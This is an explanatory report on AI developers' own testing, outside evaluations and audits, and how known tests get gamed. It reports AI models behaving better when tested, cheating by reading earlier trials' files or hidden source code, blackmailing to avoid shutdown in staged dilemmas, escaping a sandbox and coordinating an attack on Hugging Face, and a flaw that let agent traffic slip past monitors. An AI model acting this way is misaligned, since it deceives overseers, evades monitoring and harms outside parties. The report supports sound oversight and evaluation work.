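# Combining AI developers' own tests with outside audits, and whether known tests get gamed

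## What developer testing, outside testing and gaming are

Companies that build AI models test them before and after release. Outside nonprofits, consulting firms, university groups and government institutes now also test large language models, which write text and code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. In 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

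Combining a developer's own tests with outside audits raises two problems. The two sets of results must be turned into one judgement about the model, and the developer often knows something about the outside test in advance and may do well on it for that reason alone. Schools and hospitals faced the second problem long before AI companies did, so some of the evidence comes from them. The practices are new, and the vocabulary is also unsettled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

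### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a test in which a tester gives an AI system a question or a staged situation and applies a scoring rule to the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single problem with a stated criterion of success and a trial as one attempt at it. Testers run several trials because a model's answers vary between runs. The full record of a trial is its transcript, and the state of the world at the end is its outcome. The two can disagree. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps, may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a careful tester checks the database.

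The grader, which scores the answers, can be a few lines of code, another AI model or a person. Code suits multiple-choice questions and programs that either run or fail. For open-ended answers, testers often write a rubric, which sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark, and have a second model apply it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the second model's marks with human marks on a sample. It is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

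The score is usually an average over many tasks and trials. Readers need a baseline, such as how human experts do on the same tasks, to know whether 10% is strong or poor. A faulty set-up can also distort the score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Then a researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around it, the same model scored 95%.

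The developer then decides how to respond to the results. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies, or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. The developer may test and fix the model several times before deciding. Developers often publish some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

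A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer. A behaviour test, also called a propensity evaluation, measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it admits a mistake in its own code. A check of company practice examines who can copy the model, who reads the test results and who can stop a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that model tests cannot replace such checks, partly because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

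On some tests, such as those of skill at weapons-related biology, a developer hopes for a low score, and a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's skill will produce one.

### Who tests, and the trade between them

In developer self-evaluation, the company that built a model, or staff it directs, tests the model. An outside evaluator is a person or body separate from the developer that tests its models. Government testing is outside evaluation by a state institute. The institute sometimes uses a private test set, which is a set of questions it withholds from the developer and the public so that nobody can train a model on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme of this sort.

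An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It covers more than running a test on a model. For example, an outside evaluator might ask a model five hundred biology questions, while an auditor might check whether the company ran the biology tests that its own safety policy requires, and whether the published figures match the ones its staff recorded. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the term "third-party assessment" for all of this outside work.

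In an embedded assessment, outsiders have access like an employee's to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Anthropic announced the first in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies.

The developer has access, time and knowledge of the model. It can test every checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training), and its staff know which prompts bring out the model's best work. But it also wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outside evaluator has less stake in the result, a fresh perspective and often specialist knowledge, but usually has to work quickly and without the developer's level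 of access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A developer needs accurate scores for its own engineering, and Anthropic advises readers to review transcripts and build graders that a model cannot cheat. A developer's conflict of interest probably affects the scores it publishes more than the ones it uses internally. Outside testers may also depend on the companies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by UK and US government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

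### Gaming, and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. It also means artificially lowering the score on a test of dangerous skill, where the developer wants a low score. Gaming need not involve lying. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a computer-science paper on people who adapt to a scoring rule, gaming covers methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage.

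The education researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) illustrates the mechanism in *Measuring Up*. An employer wants to hire interns with large vocabularies and tests each applicant on 40 words. The test works because 40 well-chosen words are a fair sample of the thousands that a person knows. If somebody teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test, scores rise sharply and the employer can learn almost nothing from them, even though the test itself was sound. Koretz calls the result score inflation.

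In a 2008 interview with Education Week, Koretz said that scores can be inflated only if a test's content, format, style or scoring is somewhat predictable. A known test, in this sense, is one whose questions, scoring method or date the developer can learn beforehand. Each of these allows a different kind of gaming.

Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975 in work on British monetary policy. A test score is informative because high scores tend to go with real ability among models whose developers ignored the test. Once developers aim at the score, they can raise it without improving that ability, so the score becomes a weaker sign of it.

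A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. Goodhart's law predicts that it will become less reliable, but not by how much. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting-time targets in hospital emergency departments, distinguishes measuring how long patients stay, which any well-run department must do, from imposing a six-hour limit, which only stands in for the real aim of sparing people needlessly long waits. Studies of such targets in health care found both distortion and genuine improvement.

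Gaming by a company takes at least five forms:

| Form | Example | What the company must know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | The developer puts a benchmark's questions and answers into the training data, and the model recites them. | The questions |
| Tailoring training to the test's style | The developer drills the model on multiple-choice items until it can spot the odd answer out without solving the problem. | The format or scoring method |
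| Reporting only the best result | The developer tests twenty variants of a model and publishes the highest score. | Which results reach the public |
| Behaving well only around the test date | The company doubles its misuse-monitoring staff for the week of an audit. | The date |
| Answering the tester differently from ordinary users | The company connects the evaluator's account to a more cautious version of the model than customers get. | Who the tester is |

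Training on the questions can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of web text that may include published benchmarks. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, whoever put them there. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that systems trained only on a benchmark's format may also score higher than they would on unseen material. Koretz's classroom equivalent is the pupil who learns to eliminate wrong answers. Unlike the pupil who memorised 40 words, this pupil knows less than the score implies even about the material on the test.

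A developer can game a test through selective reporting without changing the model. If a model solves a task on 75% of attempts and gets three independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and the probability that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, about 42%. Both figures are correct, but a developer that publishes the 98% without mentioning the three attempts has gamed the test.

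In a sixth case, the model, not the company, reacts to the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it behaves better when tested, the result misleads the developer as much as the outside evaluator, so an honest company can still publish a false picture. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

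Models also take shortcuts that don't require such awareness. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the file history from earlier trials.

### When preparation is not gaming

If a developer learns that outside testers will try a particular jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, and fixes the weakness before they arrive, the test has improved both the model's score and its safety, as the testers wanted. Koretz similarly sorts the ways schools prepare for tests by whether they produce real gains. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively usually do, and cheating never does. Coaching, shifting lesson time towards the tested topics, and aligning lessons with the test may or may not. His "acid test" is whether the gain carries over to other measures of the same subject and to performance in the real world.

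Miller, Milli and Hardt put the distinction into mathematics in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019). Their example is a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the applicants have improved. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, only their scores have changed. Write *f* for the scoring rule and *Y* for the quality that the employer cares about. The improvement that the rule brings about is then

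$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

the average quality once people have adapted to the rule, minus the average before. Above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. This is a generous threshold. A rule that lifted scores by thirty points and quality by one would pass. Koretz asks for a gain in proficiency commensurate with the gain in score, which seems the better standard for AI models, since training can easily move both.

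A case published by Anthropic shows the difference inside one company. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove a fault seen in staged dilemmas, where a model might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the test. With about 10,000 example transcripts, the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and it fell to about 3% when the model also explained its values in the examples. Training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, held-out tests.

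They then trained a model on a small set of conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the original test with a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The test-like training came close to gaming by the definition above, although the researchers did not intend to deceive anyone and published the drawback themselves. They still think it makes sense to train directly on the target when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem.

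Repairing a faulty test is harder to classify. The rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench involved no improvement in the model, but it was not gaming if the first figure was wrong. Still, a developer has more reason to look for errors that lower its score than for errors that raise it, so honest repairs can together bias its scores upward.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a rule scoring only a symptom of quality can produce real improvement, provided that changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. Whether a developer fixes the fault or fakes the score therefore depends partly on how hard faking is.

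## Dividing the testing between the developer and outsiders

A developer that writes, runs and scores a test alone can easily fake the result. Involving an outsider makes this harder, but how much harder depends on how much of the work the outsider does. Outsiders' current involvement ranges from reading a company's report to spending weeks in its offices.

### Reviewing, testing and questioning from outside

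In the lightest arrangement, the developer does all the testing and an outsider reviews its conclusions. In May 2026, for instance, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and development. A reviewer can notice that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, or that a test was too easy to support it. But the developer assembles the evidence, so the reviewer probably won't learn about tests the developer ran but left out.

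An outsider can instead run its own tests before release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Most outside evaluations so far have taken this form, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI. The evaluator sends prompts to a checkpoint of the model through an API, the interface that lets one program query another. The developer no longer picks the questions or marks the answers, but it still chooses which version to hand over. If that version refuses dangerous requests, a biology test will measure refusals as well as skill, and people may mistake a low score caused by refusals for a lack of skill.

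Even a perfect test of one model says little about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the risk:

- The company may run riskier models elsewhere, such as research versions or internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- It may change a filter, the model's standing instructions or its tools after the test, and so change how it behaves.
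- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that chains many of its steps together.
- A company with a well-guarded public service may guard its training servers badly, and a thief who copies the model gets it without the safeguards.

An outsider can learn some of this through written questions and interviews, which can cover things that no test of a model reveals, such as how many AI agents a company runs internally, what they have access to and who reads the logs. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as non-public information, including how the companies were using those models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group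 of agents running on their own without people knowing. An outsider that approaches several companies at once can also make comparisons that no single developer could.

A questionnaire relies on the company's own answers, which may be false because the company is lying or because it doesn't know the truth. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026 and that OpenAI was not aware of it at the time. If an evaluator had asked OpenAI that week whether its agents were under control, OpenAI could have sincerely given a wrong answer.

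### Working inside the company

METR worked inside Anthropic before Accenture did. Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One made the system misclassify some of the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far for embedding testers, because a tester with only API access would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

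The pilot was small and covered only some of the monitoring systems. One person found several flaws in three weeks, which suggests that more remained, though the number is unknown.

The second engagement was an investigation of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

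Being on site let the investigators ask how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first one fell short. Charnock and colleagues also list severe limits. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

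OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. Fortune reported that the company asked the outsiders to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although their published report gives a range starting on 26 June. OpenAI's own 37-page account, released on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, covers what led up to the attack and the days that followed. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but they depend largely on OpenAI to learn how the company prepared and responded.

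An embedded assessor also relies on what employees are willing to say. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Such fear would weaken any assessment that depends on interviews.

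### Testing by governments

A government institute can bring knowledge that private evaluators lack, especially about weapons and national security. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reported that the testers would also get versions with reduced safeguards. Testing these versions helps evaluators avoid mistaking a refusal for inability.

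Government testing of this kind focuses on national security threats. It is a poor way to check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and the public may learn little about what the testers found.

### How much confidence an audit buys

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far people can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The paper gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

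| Level | What the auditors get | What they can catch | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, through an API; the option of switching filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
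| 2: moderate | Months or more; a partial view of the inner workings of several systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; full access to every model; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
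| 4: very high | Continuous checks down to the computer chips; several independent teams; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Very little beyond the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor can say more about the same claim at higher audit levels. Suppose a company states that its new model cannot help much with cyberattacks. A level 1 auditor could report finding no sign of this ability in three weeks of testing. A level 2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when somebody else reran them, and that the company followed its release procedure. A level 3 auditor could say that the company had no other large model that it had not disclosed. Level 4 is meant for parties who expect each other to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest uses such as verifying an agreement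 between the United States and China.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for gaming. A level 2 auditor can spot a company that publishes only its best scores and also checks that the tested model is the one customers get, neither of which a level 1 auditor can do with any confidence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027, the last two only with heavy investment. METR's two engagements in 2026 went deeper than level 1 in places, since its people saw internal systems. But one lasted weeks and the other days, each covered a small part of the company, and neither amounts to level 2. The scale is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that audits at the higher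 levels catch the problems they are meant to catch.

### What the law requires and what companies only promise

Two accounts disagree about whether outside evaluation is required, and each is partly right. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required it and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it. Charnock and colleagues count an EU code and an Illinois statute among existing requirements.

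The AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, or they can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that sign the Code, however, commit under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks "in addition to internal model evaluations". These risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

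A signatory can skip the outside test in two situations, one of which is when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually an earlier one that has been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code. Three conditions apply:

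- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

The company judges all three itself, so the exemption from outside testing depends on its own tests, on which it would like to score low. The Code tells signatories to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, but no outside evaluator has to check the scores. Anyone who relies on this exemption as evidence of safety should ask for the benchmark results.

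Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audit becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement, and Illinois's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

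The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires a company to be audited but does not require an outside test of each model. The auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, chiefly by publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting on new models. The company must explain in the framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must state in its reports how far outside evaluators took part. A company that seldom used outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

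Federal reviews of AI models in the United States are voluntary on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period had shrunk to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. The White House then drew up a review framework and showed it to selected companies, but Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to the president in September asking for its release. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell what a review covers or what passing one means. Companies also have reasons beyond goodwill to agree to reviews. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*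 (2026) reported in July that Washington had stepped in twice within five weeks to restrict or delay access to leading models.

The pledge that six companies signed in September 2026 is even looser. Trump described the one-page document as "morally binding", and CNBC noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to. Companies' own safety policies are similarly loose. In theirs, Anthropic promises outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

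Two California laws signed in the autumn of 2026 set up a state registry of AI auditors and a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, also provides for such organisations. None of these measures yet requires a company to hire one.

### The dispute over who should measure

People who want outsiders to do the testing instead of companies argue from the record of other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler explosion in a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, the forerunner of the TÜV bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. It also cites Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning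 millions in consulting fees from the company. But Andersen was an outsider, so the case shows that moving measurement out of a company achieves little if the measurer still depends on that company for business.

The evidence from AI is more direct, though there is little of it. OpenAI did not notice its agents attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that models under cybersecurity testing had broken into the systems of three organisations, and that it had not noticed at first. METR's pilot found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed. The developers could have missed these problems without anyone acting in bad faith.

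According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI sits inside the companies, and insurers have no trusted outsider whose judgment they could use to price the risk of a catastrophe. There is also a case for making outside scrutiny compulsory. Charnock and colleagues point out that while embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company that accepts one risks embarrassing findings and lawsuits that a rival avoids by refusing.

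The companies accept outside testing. In June and July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals that Axios found remarkably similar, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed third parties should test AI systems. In the companies' policies, however, outside tests supplement their own. They have practical reasons for this. There are few evaluators. NPR's sources put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If those people move into companies' offices, someone else has to take over their pre-release tests. Outsiders inside a company may also learn trade secrets, and a court can order the company to hand over what they write, as a US judge did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

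Outside testers make mistakes too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays a report that Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured a cybersecurity test of a Meta model. The model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. But test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic had also failed to keep models off the internet, so the episode is a reason to improve containment everywhere rather than to keep testing in-house.

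The shortage of evaluators is the industry's strongest argument, and it will probably remain so for a few years. It is a reason to use outsiders sparingly, but not to let the developer decide where to use them. Outsiders are most useful where the developer hopes for a particular answer or where its own staff may miss a fault. Developers should keep doing the constant, repetitive testing of a changing model, and outsiders should check a sample of those tests.

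On that basis, a reasonable division of the work is as follows.

| What the company claims | What the developer does | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Tests for it throughout training | A specialist evaluator or government institute runs its own tests on a version without safeguards |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Builds the safeguards and repairs the holes that testers find | Red-teamers attack the system that customers will get |
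| The model does not deceive its users or cut corners | Tests checkpoints during training | Embedded evaluators run their own tests and read transcripts |
| The company can see what its internal agents are doing | Runs the monitoring | Embedded evaluators try to get past it |
| The company followed its safety policy | Keeps records of its decisions | An auditor reads the records and interviews staff, at level 2 or above |
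| The published scores are complete and correct | Publishes all its runs | An auditor reruns a sample |
| The new model is no riskier than the last one | Runs the comparison benchmarks | An evaluator reruns them before the company claims an exemption |
| The company has explained an incident fully | Preserves the logs and writes its own account | Investigators choose the dates and questions themselves |
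| The company has no undisclosed large models | Accounts for its computing | No outsider can yet confirm this; it would take level 3 or 4 |

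## Setting the terms of an outside test

Before it can start, an outside evaluator needs the company to provide the unreleased model, usually some documents and staff time, and often permission to publish. This gives the company bargaining power. Companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR. Under poor terms, an evaluator can produce a reassuring report about a dangerous model, so readers have to judge the terms along with the results.

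### The AEF-1 standard

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted a common standard, AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and includes a checklist of questions about how the evaluation was run and what ties the evaluator has to the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' skill in biology, helped to write it and has described how it applies each part:

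- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will use, and for another without safeguards. If the access was insufficient, its report says so.
- **Conflicts of interest.** No developer controls SecureBio's work, no payment depends on the results, and SecureBio discloses its other ties.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing.
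- **Transparent methods and results.** The report lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and dates of access.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio may withhold dangerous details or trade secrets, and states whether the gaps affect its conclusions. Developers may not remove unfavourable findings.

Evaluators, not developers, adopt the AEF-1 standard. An evaluator that gets too little time or access can still test the model and disclose the shortfall, so the standard works mostly as a disclosure rule for the terms a developer controls. The rule is still useful, because without it readers would probably never have learned how little time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model.

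### Access to the model

An evaluator may get anything from an ordinary account to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Access | What it lets a tester find out | Why a developer may hesitate | How its absence weakens the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | How the product treats its users | Little reason to | Nobody outside has tested the product at all |
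| Version without safeguards | What a user could do after getting past the safeguards | A leaked copy would be dangerous | A low score may mean only that the model refused |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer | How the model reached its answer, including by cheating | Rivals could learn from them | The report counts successes but cannot fully explain them |
| Weights | Whether retraining removes the safeguards, and what happens inside the model | A thief would have the whole model | Testers depend on versions that the developer prepared |

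SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, illustrates why the second row matters. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that an early version with the separate biology filters switched off rarely refused, so the filters had accounted for nearly all the refusals. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen every request refused and missed the weakness.

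For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning traces and a version without safeguards. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. A score reported alone could therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than twenty, and a tester who can read what the model did is much more likely to notice such an error.

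Private evaluators seldom get a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission demand them, along with hosting infrastructure and every level of access a company gives its own employees. It argued that some systemic risks cannot be found through an interface alone. An evaluator could work with the weights on the company's machines, which would remove much of the risk of theft.

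### Time

In its disclosure on the first Astra model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio stated that OpenAI had agreed to an evaluation period of five business days. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the five days, but then received "4 business days (6 calendar days)", according to NPR.

This does not make SecureBio's findings wrong. If testers find a dangerous skill in four days, the model has it, and more time would only have shown how far it goes. If they find nothing, the reader learns much less, because the testers may have run out of time before finding the right prompts. Cutting the scope also leaves some questions untested, so the list of tests an evaluator dropped matters as much as the results of the tests it ran.

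Testing went better for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. The test took about three working weeks, still short of 20 days, but SecureBio had time to find the weak refusals and test OpenAI's response to them. Under the first Astra timetable, access would have ended around the time of the preliminary findings.

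Dave Kasten of Palisade Research also called 10 to 14 days' notice common. That time has to cover preparation as well as testing, and he expects the shortage to get worse. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. Four days would be hard to defend as adequate under AEF-1.

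Developers have a practical reason to keep tests late and short. A model changes until shortly before release, so a long early test examines a version that nobody will use. The GPT-6.2 Astra arrangement addressed this by giving SecureBio an early version and later the launch candidates.

### Who chooses the tests

Developers can give outside testers useful advice on how to test a model. OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent, and a tester who ignored such help might underestimate the model. But if the developer also picks the tests, the outsider mostly repeats work the company has already done. When a report's topics and benchmarks all match the company's system card, readers have reason to ask who chose them.

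The evaluator also has to protect its questions. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations, withholds the answers to its private tests, and reports summary statistics so that a developer cannot work on individual tasks. It says its procedures hold up even if a company breaks the contract, a sensible precaution because a breach would be hard to prove.

### Payment and other ties

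Every arrangement so far for funding outside tests leaves evaluators somewhat dependent on the industry. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which ones pay. Charging a developer puts the expense on the company that profits from the model, but it also gives an evaluator that wants the next contract a reason to be lenient.

METR takes no money from AI companies, and no donations made by their employees or at their direction. It is funded by donations and a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Few other evaluators could count on such funding, and METR still needs the companies for access and for free use of their models.

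METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule against all ties would therefore exclude almost everyone qualified to test. Disclosure is the minimum, and the evaluator can also keep the people with the closest ties out of decisions they might sway.

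Accenture both assesses Anthropic and promotes its tools, which is harder to defend on those grounds. A damaging finding about Claude could make those tools harder to sell. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it, and Anthropic did not respond. Days after the announcement, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, unless the sales partnership is too small to count as significant.

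As a large firm, Accenture can supply staff that the nonprofits lack, and it does not depend on one client. Arthur Andersen had the same advantages, but its audits of Enron still failed.

AEF-1 has gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that its question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still a truthful "No".

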